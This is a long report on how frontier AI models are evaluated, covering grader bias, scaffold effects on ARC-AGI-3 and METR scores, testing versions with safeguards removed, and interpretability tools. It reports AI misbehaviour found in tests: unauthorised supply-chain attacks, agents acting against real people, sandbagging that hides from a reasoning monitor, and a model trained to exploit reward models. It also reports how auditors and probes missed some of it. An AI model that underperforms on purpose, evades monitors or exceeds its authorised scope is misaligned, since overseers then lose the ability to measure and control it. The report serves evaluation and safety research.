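Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier graders and those of small open-weight graders. This suggests that small graders could catch errors that frontier graders miss, but they were right only 66% of the time on the same pairs. The table uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a second grader checked 1,000 verdicts from a frontier grader that is right 92% of the time.

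| Second grader | Mistakes it would dispute (of 80) | Correct verdicts it would dispute (of 920) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model from another developer | 32 | 32 |
| Small open-weight model | 44 | 304 |

The open-weight grader catches more of the mistakes, 44 rather than 32, but people would have to review 348 disputes instead of 64 to find them. The extra review may be worthwhile for a few hundred important transcripts, but it would be hard to sustain for millions of pages.

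The low correlation may also disappear as open-weight models improve. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. An open-weight grader good enough to read complicated transcripts may therefore share more of a frontier grader's mistakes than the small models in this test did. It may also have been trained on a frontier model's output, which could bring back preference leakage.

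### Human labels and statistical correction

An evaluator can also have people label a random sample and use it to correct the grader's overall rate. In the example of the hypothetical charity, the grader reported a violation rate of 1% when the true rate was 5%. If people label 500 random transcripts from a much larger set, they should find about 25 violations, of which the grader flagged about 5. The 20 it missed are 4% of the sample. Adding that 4% to the grader's overall rate of 1% gives an estimate of 5%, give or take about 1.7 percentage points.

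This remedy works whatever the source of the grader's errors, so it is the most general of them. It also shows how little a bad grader contributes. The 500 labels alone would have given an estimate of 5%, give or take 1.9 points, so using the grader saved the charity only about a fifth of the labels it would otherwise have needed for the same precision.

Better graders save more human labels, but Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that if a grader is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Evaluators of a new frontier model will often face this limit, because the strongest available grader may be no more capable than that model.

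Human labels can also correct for family bias. Li and colleagues tried several ways to stop GPT-4 from favouring models trained on its output. Instructions and paraphrasing didn't help, but adjusting its verdicts with a held-out calibration set did. GPT-4's errors in favour of those models had exceeded its errors against them by 17.8 points, and the adjustment cut that gap to 7.3 points.

Correction fails where people make the same mistakes as the grader. It also depends on labels that can be unreliable even for ordinary answers. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained researchers agreed on only about two thirds of 400 comparisons. Random samples can also miss rare behaviour. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000, a random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including any sabotage. An evaluator would usually conclude from the sample that no correction is needed, although the grader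 might have missed every act of sabotage. For something that rare, the evaluator would need planted examples.

### Graders that run code

A program that runs the target's code and checks the result isn't biased toward familiar writing. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, running the tests caught the failing code that GPT-5 had graded as passing. When the desired outcome can be written as a test, running the test is usually better than asking a model to grade the result.

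But the program checks only what its author thought of. If the scoring accepts a shortcut, as METR's first pass did with GPT-5.4, every model that takes the shortcut gets credit, so two evaluators who use the same tests can report the same inflated score. If a language model wrote the tests, they may also omit cases that related models tend to miss.

Many of the questions in a sabotage test have no program that can check the answers. Code can count the examples in a training file and check their format, but it can't easily tell whether a model made them weak on purpose. Evaluators still need a person or another language model to judge that.

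## How the scaffold changes the score in ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons

The scaffold affects what a model does, and so affects its score even when the grading is perfect. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in a scaffold that treats every company's models alike and 99.9% in one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

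### What differed between the two ARC-AGI-3 runs

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. Both of Astra's scores come from the benchmark's semi-private set, which is separate from the games anyone can play online.

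A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold must supply the history each time the model chooses an action. A reasoning model like Astra also writes private reasoning before it acts. ARC Prize's Standard harness does not carry that reasoning over to the next action, so the model has to rely on the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation grows long.

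OpenAI had drawn attention to this problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's staff, so they read some of its games. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to figure out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced this truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

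In that test, a developer ran its own model on public games, which anyone can practise on. ARC Prize's September results are stronger evidence because an outside organisation found the same kind of effect on games outside the public set.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
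| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the adapter's lead over the Standard harness ranges from about 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort, and the adapter run was always cheaper. The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Scores in the adapter are all so close to 100% that they no longer show which settings are better.

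ARC Prize says the Standard harness measures how models from different companies compare under the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many news reports, including TNW's, then compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, but roughly 37 of the 92 points in the popular comparison came from changing the scaffold.

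The same interface can also handicap some models more than others, because a model that plans in private reasoning loses more when the scaffold discards that reasoning than a model that writes its plans in visible notes. ARC Prize accepts this because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. That is a reasonable condition for a benchmark of general intelligence, but an evaluator who wants to know how much damage a product could do needs to test it with the memory it will have in use.

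### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR's experience was quite different. METR measures most of its time horizons with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and sceptics suspected that these held the models back. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

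METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these scaffolds with the developers' own coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To see how much the results depended on chance, METR used bootstrapping, which means redrawing the sample many times and recalculating the result. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about the same as a coin toss. Codex beat METR's Triframe in only 14.5%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Earlier tests with three other models hadn't found major improvements from the developers' scaffolds either.

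METR worried that it had given the developers' scaffolds too few tokens, so it raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens. The time horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts from tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than the default scaffold. In some of these, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. METR looked for unfair failures only in the developers' scaffolds, which would favour them, but they still didn't outperform the default.

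One likely reason is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking in on the work, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often still finished by offering to do more for a user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

The result leaves room for a moderate gain. A METR researcher, commenting on the critical LessWrong forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, agreed that METR's confidence intervals are large and that it has too few long tasks. METR also tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, a related model that may be much better at using the Codex scaffold. METR doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would matter a lot to anyone using the number to judge risk.

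METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. METR therefore compared each developer's product with whichever of these two METR scaffolds worked better for that developer's model. An evaluator with only one of the scaffolds might have found that one of the products helped, because the comparison for that model would have used the weaker scaffold.

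The scaffold had a large effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3 and little effect on METR's time horizons, apparently because the scaffolds METR compared were more alike. METR describes Codex as a simple loop similar to ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in whether the model can use its earlier reasoning at all. Who made the scaffold seems to matter less than whether it removes something the model depends on. If so, an evaluator could often fix its own scaffold by preserving the model's reasoning, without adopting the developer's whole product, provided the developer's interface allows this.

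### Which set-up choices move scores most

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, found that the scaffold affects the score more than any other choice in a test's set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. The wording of the prompt mattered much less on a simple test, GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions. One model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and randomness settings, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

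The largest source of variation overall was the company that hosted the model, especially for open-weight models. Some hosts cut answers short or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. In one case, the reasoning effort setting never reached the host, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. These problems were worse for newer models, which evaluators most want to test quickly. Epoch counted every error as a wrong answer in this experiment, which it doesn't do for its usual published scores, so a careful evaluator would see a smaller effect.

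If a host serves an open-weight model badly, evaluators can try another host. Before release, a closed model is usually available only through its developer's service, so evaluators can't compare services to check whether a low score comes from a fault in the service or a weakness in the model.

The limit on how much computation an agent can use also affects its score. UK AISI found that raising this limit changes how fast the most capable models appear to be improving, so a fixed limit can distort a trend as well as a single score.

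### Neutral scaffolds and developers' scaffolds

A neutral scaffold tends to leave an elicitation gap, the part of a model's ability that the test does not bring out. The developer's own scaffold can close that gap, but it may contain tuning that the evaluator cannot inspect.

Epoch warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks hill-climbing, or adjusting the set-up until the score on that test rises, even though the model may be no better at anything else. An evaluator can do this by accident, and a developer who built the scaffold may have done it long before the evaluation. Open-source code like Codex's doesn't expose everything. In the Provider Adapter, even ARC Prize can't read Astra's preserved reasoning. If OpenAI had tuned its compaction on similar puzzle games, some of the skill that came from the tuning would look like Astra's. Nothing suggests that it did, and OpenAI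 says it uses the same features in ChatGPT and Codex, but ARC Prize has to take most of this on trust.

Even a neutral scaffold may have been built for a particular model. METR originally developed Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, though it considers the scaffold suited to reasoning models in general.

How much hidden tuning matters depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. If a model carries out a dangerous task in the developer's product, the scaffold's share of the result matters little, because a criminal could use the same product. Hidden tuning matters a lot when the evaluator is comparing two companies' models. A failure in a neutral scaffold is weak evidence that a model can't do something, so an evaluator who wants to reassure people of this should also run the developer's scaffold and rely on the higher score.

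ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores for future models, with clear labels. An evaluator could learn more by running several companies' models in each scaffold where possible, since better memory should help most models, while tuning for one family should mainly help that family.

### OpenAI's advice on elicitation

OpenAI's May 2026 advice to evaluators also says that the choice of scaffold should depend on what the evaluation is meant to show. To estimate the most a model can do, OpenAI recommends the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably have. To compare models, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using a shared scaffold or a fixed set of them. To test safeguards, it recommends the strongest attack the relevant kind of attacker could mount. OpenAI calls it "a measurement failure" when a scaffold or budget prevents a model from showing an ability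 it has. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, OpenAI says evaluators should report the result as a lower bound.

This is a developer's view, but most of it is sound, and it fits what Epoch found. OpenAI even describes METR's small, fixed set of scaffolds as appropriate for comparing models. It also asks evaluators to report the expected cost per success, which is useful because a model that succeeds one time in twenty can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap.

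Some of OpenAI's advice deserves more caution. OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents, but it optimised Codex for its own models, so a Claude or Gemini model might do worse in it for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenAI also warns, correctly, that tests of safeguards can overstate a risk if the attackers get too large a budget, but a developer has an obvious interest in what budget counts as too large.

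Developers' corrections are also likely to be selective. OpenAI investigated ARC-AGI-3's scaffold because Sol's score was embarrassingly low. A company has much less reason to look for a fault that makes its model seem better than it is. Evaluators should therefore expect plenty of help from developers in finding scaffold faults that lower scores, but should themselves look for faults that inflate scores.

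OpenAI leaves tests of misalignment out of its advice because nobody yet understands well how scaffolds affect them. A scaffold that lets a model work for longer may also change how the model misbehaves. This problem applies to UK AISI's sabotage tests, which imitated Claude Code.

### Versions with reduced safeguards

A good scaffold can't reveal an ability that the model refuses to use. For example, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, well below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions or answered them only partly. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%.

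Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16, for a possible maximum of 54. Matching the experts would take 48, so Astra would have needed to get at least 10 of the refused questions right. OpenAI used the higher figure and treated the model as high-risk. Testing a version that didn't refuse would have shown directly whether Astra could match the experts.

Evaluators need to know which safeguards the developer removed, because removing some of them can change the model being tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes refusals trained into the model, classifiers that monitor for misuse, and later detection of suspicious activity. The developer can switch off the classifiers for one tester, as OpenAI did for METR and Redwood's investigation, without changing the model. The refusals are part of the model's weights, so removing them usually takes more training, which produces a slightly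 different model.

For a closed model, both steps need the developer's cooperation. UK AISI says it can have the filters disabled because it is a trusted testing partner. It also notes that anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after release, so it needs no permission for those models.

Before Astra's release, UK AISI tested it with the cyber classifiers off to see whether it would attack software it wasn't authorized to attack during a simulated security test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state what was in scope. UK AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

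Switching off the classifiers made sense here because they might have blocked the attacks, and UK AISI would then have learned more about the classifiers than about the model. Training away Astra's refusals would have been a mistake, because this test measured what the model chooses to do, and the extra training could have changed its choices. A test of what a model is able to do does require training away refusals, so a reduced-safeguard version that suits one test may not suit the other.

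In December, UK AISI published a test of ability that used Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building, with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. With safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and Sol never succeeded.

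UK AISI calls these results minimum capabilities. As Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains, better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve them. But the task was easier because no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and because a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The results are therefore a minimum for this particular network, and a correctly configured one might have taken more work to attack.

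Testing without filters is also dangerous. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a UK AISI cyber evaluation in which the developers' classifiers were off and the agents had access to the open internet. Developers have a good reason to limit who receives versions with reduced safeguards, but these limits also let them decide who can measure their models' most dangerous abilities.

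### How an evaluator could check the version it received

After UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards. The Turkish news channel TRT Haber reported the reply in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The reply doesn't show whether the safeguards were the only difference between the two versions, and any assurance that they were would be an attestation.

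Honest mistakes are more likely than deception. In September, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured its own evaluations. When UK AISI studied how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long cyber runs. UK AISI could spot that fault because missing text is obvious. A slightly weaker model would be harder to spot because its answers would be complete and plausible, only slightly worse.

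The simplest check is to ask for the model both with and without safeguards and compare the two. The version with safeguards should refuse forbidden requests that the other answers, and both should do about equally well on harmless tasks. Epoch's experiment shows why such comparisons help, since the identical scores at three levels of reasoning effort were a sign that the setting wasn't taking effect.

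Small differences are hard to detect this way. If both versions succeed on about 80% of 200 harmless tasks, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 8 percentage points. The evaluator would need around 1,400 tasks to bring it down to 3 points.

Harmless tasks also can't rule out a weakness confined to the dangerous subject. The reduced-safeguard version might write software as well as the public model but give incomplete answers about attacks, because some of its safety training remains. The evaluator can't easily check this against the public model after release, since that model's safeguards block such questions. It could instead compare the two on permitted tasks that need similar skills, such as finding and fixing flaws in the evaluator's own code. If the reduced-safeguard version did much worse, the evaluator would have good reason to ask the developer why.

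More technical checks require access that outsiders rarely have. Epoch notes that evaluators can sometimes detect whether a host has compressed a model to save money, but they need their own correctly installed copy, knowledge of the host's software, and control over settings such as the random seed. For a closed model, the developer could instead record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Someone the evaluator trusts would have to confirm that the hash came from the model that was running. Ordinary safety training would also change the hash, so a mismatch with the public version wouldn't prove that anything was wrong.

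Even the right version of a model may not show its full ability. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's score on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when it was instructed to underperform. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. A low score could therefore come from a weak snapshot, leftover safeguards or deliberate underperformance, and the evaluator might have trouble telling which. These tests don't show that Astra would underperform without being instructed to.

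These doubts do little to weaken the finding that both Astra models could break into Zero Energy, since a weaker version than promised would have made success less likely. The 29.2% attack rate is a less reliable estimate for the public model, because an unfinished snapshot might behave worse than the final one. Sol's failure on Zero Energy may not show a lack of ability, because leftover refusals or an unsuitable scaffold could have caused it.

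## Sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing tools released by developers

A low test score doesn't reveal whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. Interpretability tools could help by showing what happens inside the model while it answers. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have released some of these tools for free, but only for open-weight models, which don't include Gemini or Claude.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

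As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each number usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading them one by one reveals little. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network trained to find these directions by rewriting each list of activations as a sum of only a few of them.

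Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the equations. If x is a list of n activations, an encoder computes how active each of M features is, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from those features:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

M is much larger than n. The W terms are tables of weights and the b terms are constants, and training sets both. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the SAE's dictionary. In Gemma Scope, σ is a function called JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

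L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the number of active features. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and nobody could interpret the result.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and on some text they are x = (2, 4). The dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and the constants are zero. Before the threshold, the features have values 2, 4 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. If every threshold is 4.2, only the third feature stays active, and the decoder returns 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52). The reconstruction error is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64, so with λ = 1 the loss is 1.64.

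Different thresholds would activate the first two features instead. These rebuild x exactly, but the loss is 2 because two features are active, so training would favour the single feature. With λ = 0.5, training would favour the pair, because its loss is 1 and the single feature's is 1.14. If the first feature stood for French text, the second for legal language and the third for French law, both descriptions would be reasonable, and whoever chose λ would have decided which one the user sees.

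### How circuit tracing works

An SAE shows which features are active at one point in the model, but not how the model got from the prompt to its answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for following the steps in between.

The method replaces each layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that transforms the activations and is hard to interpret, with a transcoder. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict the block's output from its input, using a few active features. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model built this way predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

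To study a single prompt, the researchers add back everything the transcoders got wrong. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The replacement model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the researchers can draw an attribution graph. The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the transcoders' errors and the possible outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has the strength

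A = a × w

where a is the activity of the first feature and w is the weight connecting the two. The arrows into a feature add up to its activity before the threshold. For example, a feature might receive 3 from another feature, 1 from a token and 2 from an error node. A third of its input then has no explanation, because error nodes have no incoming arrows and the trail ends there.

In one example, the model correctly completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their first letters, to the answer. The method did much worse when the model refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This is a serious limitation for evaluators, whose prompts are often unusual.

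Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. When the model had to pick the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed a feature that led it to answer "B", but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The two models' responses were fairly similar one layer after a change but diverged quickly over later layers.

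### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic released

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to Gemma 3 and added transcoders. Anthropic's library, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), generates attribution graphs for open-weight models, and people can explore the graphs in a browser on the website Neuronpedia.

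| Release | Models | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B (every layer) and 27B (three layers) | SAEs, plus transcoders for 2B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B (every layer), in base and chat versions | SAEs and transcoders, with cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B only |
| Anthropic's library | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B in the launch examples | Software that draws and tests attribution graphs |

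Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the public library, *circuit-tracer*, needs access to a model's weights and, according to its documentation, pre-trained transcoders for that model. For the Gemma examples, Anthropic used transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope. An evaluator who used Anthropic's library to confirm a Gemma Scope result would therefore be using software from two companies, but the features in both the original result and the check could come from the same Google team.

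The releases still let outsiders test the methods. Some of the strongest evidence against SAEs comes from researchers using Gemma Scope. But a method that works on Gemma may fail on a much larger model, and only someone with access to the larger model can check.

### The choices an outside user inherits

An SAE can learn only concepts that appear in its training text. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope on text from the same distribution as the first Gemma model's training data, which outsiders don't have. For the chat versions in Gemma Scope 2, it used prompts from two public collections and responses from the Gemma models. Ordinary chats rarely include requests to sabotage research, so an SAE trained on them may have no feature for sabotage.

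The choice of layers limits which parts of a model a user can examine. For Gemma 2 27B, Gemma Scope covers only layers 10, 22 and 34. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer but offers the full range of dictionary sizes at only four depths in each model.

Dictionary size affects how finely an SAE divides concepts. Gemma Scope's dictionaries range from about 16,000 features to about a million. A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have many narrower ones in a large dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. An evaluator who watched a single "deception" feature could similarly miss deception in contexts that feature doesn't cover.

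Finally, users usually rely on feature labels written by another language model. In the method McDougall and colleagues describe, the labelling model reads passages where a feature is active and passages where it isn't, then writes a label to explain the feature. To score the label, they give the model new passages and ask it to predict from the label where the feature is active. A high score shows that the label predicts the feature's activity on those passages, but not that the target model uses the feature as the label suggests.

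*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether such metrics show what a model has learned. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a score that doesn't distinguish it from a trained model is poor evidence of learning. People mislabel features too. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues labelled a feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it was specific to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They could correct the label because they could test every case in their arithmetic task, which nobody can do for a feature labelled "deception".

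### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

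The result suggests that deeper access helps, but it does not show how much the SAEs contributed, because the winning teams also had the training data. The experiment was also very small. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that the failing team was the one with the least access.

Anthropic could also train SAEs on the model the investigators were studying, an advantage that an outsider testing a closed model would usually lack. An evaluator could reproduce the three winning teams' conditions only if the developer supplied both the model's internals and its training data.

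### UK AISI's auditing games for sandbagging

Anthropic's game had one model, which did have a hidden problem. UK AISI included models without one in its own games, to see whether investigators would also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Most of the team came from UK AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI, and one co-author was from Anthropic.

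For the main game, a red team prepared five models, two that deliberately underperformed on some tests and three that were benign. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as using double negatives, that didn't affect their scores but might look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect something in a model's activations. The team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three benign models. The probes had correctly pointed to the other sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them.

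In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that type of task. But benign models sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't reliably identify a sandbagger. The blue team classified two of the five correctly.

The blue team didn't use SAEs, because training them for each model would have taken too much time and effort. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs that the interpretability company Goodfire had released for Llama 3.3 70B, the open-weight model the red team had used to make both sandbaggers. Some of the most active features had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which could have been weak evidence of sandbagging. These features tended to appear more in the sandbaggers than in the original Llama model.

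But the original model might have looked suspicious too. Its most active feature during the tests had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. A blue team that saw this label might have wrongly accused the model. Another promising feature stood out only after the researchers adjusted for its usual activity, and the clearest comparisons required versions of the models that the blue team didn't have. The researchers remain "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped.

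They also knew which models were sandbagging when they looked at the features. With tens of thousands of labels to choose from, people who know the answer can usually find some that fit it. A fair test would give the SAEs to a new team that didn't know which models were sandbagging.

### Whether SAEs do better than simple probes

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, probes trained on their features should detect those concepts especially well when training examples are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They trained some probes on features from Gemma Scope's SAEs and others directly on Gemma 2 9B's activations.

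For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on a validation set and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. Under normal conditions, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training data or made one answer much rarer. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than the ordinary methods when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test text differed from the training text, for example by being in another language.

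*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers compared them with a strong enough simple method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that SAEs were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and their team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on SAEs. The team includes people who built Gemma Scope, so bias against the method is an unlikely explanation.

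Some interpretability researchers reply that classification is the wrong test of SAEs, because there was never much reason to expect interpretable features to help with it. A probe needs labelled examples, so evaluators can build one only for a problem they have already thought of. In Anthropic's auditing game, nobody could have trained a probe for the hidden objective without first knowing what it was. An SAE might have shown the investigators where to look.

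That is a good reply, but it implies that SAEs are useful mainly for generating suspicions, which the evaluator must then check another way. A probe for something broad, such as deception, can also catch problems nobody specifically anticipated, as one did with a sandbagging model in UK AISI's game.

Circuit tracing has produced at least one encouraging result. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* reports that a classifier could use the structure of attribution graphs to predict which reasoning steps were wrong. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents the new sparse autoencoders as a useful tool for the community, but confirms that fundamental research on them remains a low priority.

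Probes also let an evaluator work more independently, because it can quickly choose the examples, write the labels and train the probe itself. It still needs the model's activations, but it doesn't rely on a feature dictionary that someone else trained.

### When an outsider could retrain the tools

Anyone with enough computing power can train a new SAE for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the evaluator the model's activations on billions of tokens of text, or let the evaluator train the SAE on the developer's machines.

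Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computing power to produce the full Gemma Scope collection as was used to train GPT-3, and they stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. But an evaluator may need only one layer. Eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary of 131,000 features. At that speed, processing the 8 billion tokens used for such a dictionary would take about a day. The evaluator would also have to compute the layer's activations, and storing them would take about 100 tebibytes for Gemma 2 9B.

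Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B. At an assumed $3 an hour, the training would cost about $630 and $11,500 respectively. Failed attempts and staff time would add to the cost, but many evaluators could afford it.

The same work on a larger model would cost much more. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, compared with 5 million and 3 billion in the estimate for Gemma 2 9B. If the cost grows in proportion to both, the Haiku run would take at least 32 times as long, or about 123,000 hours and $370,000, assuming Haiku is no smaller than Gemma 2 9B. A government institute could pay that for an important test, but it would still need the developer's permission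 to study a closed model, so access is a bigger obstacle than cost for those models.

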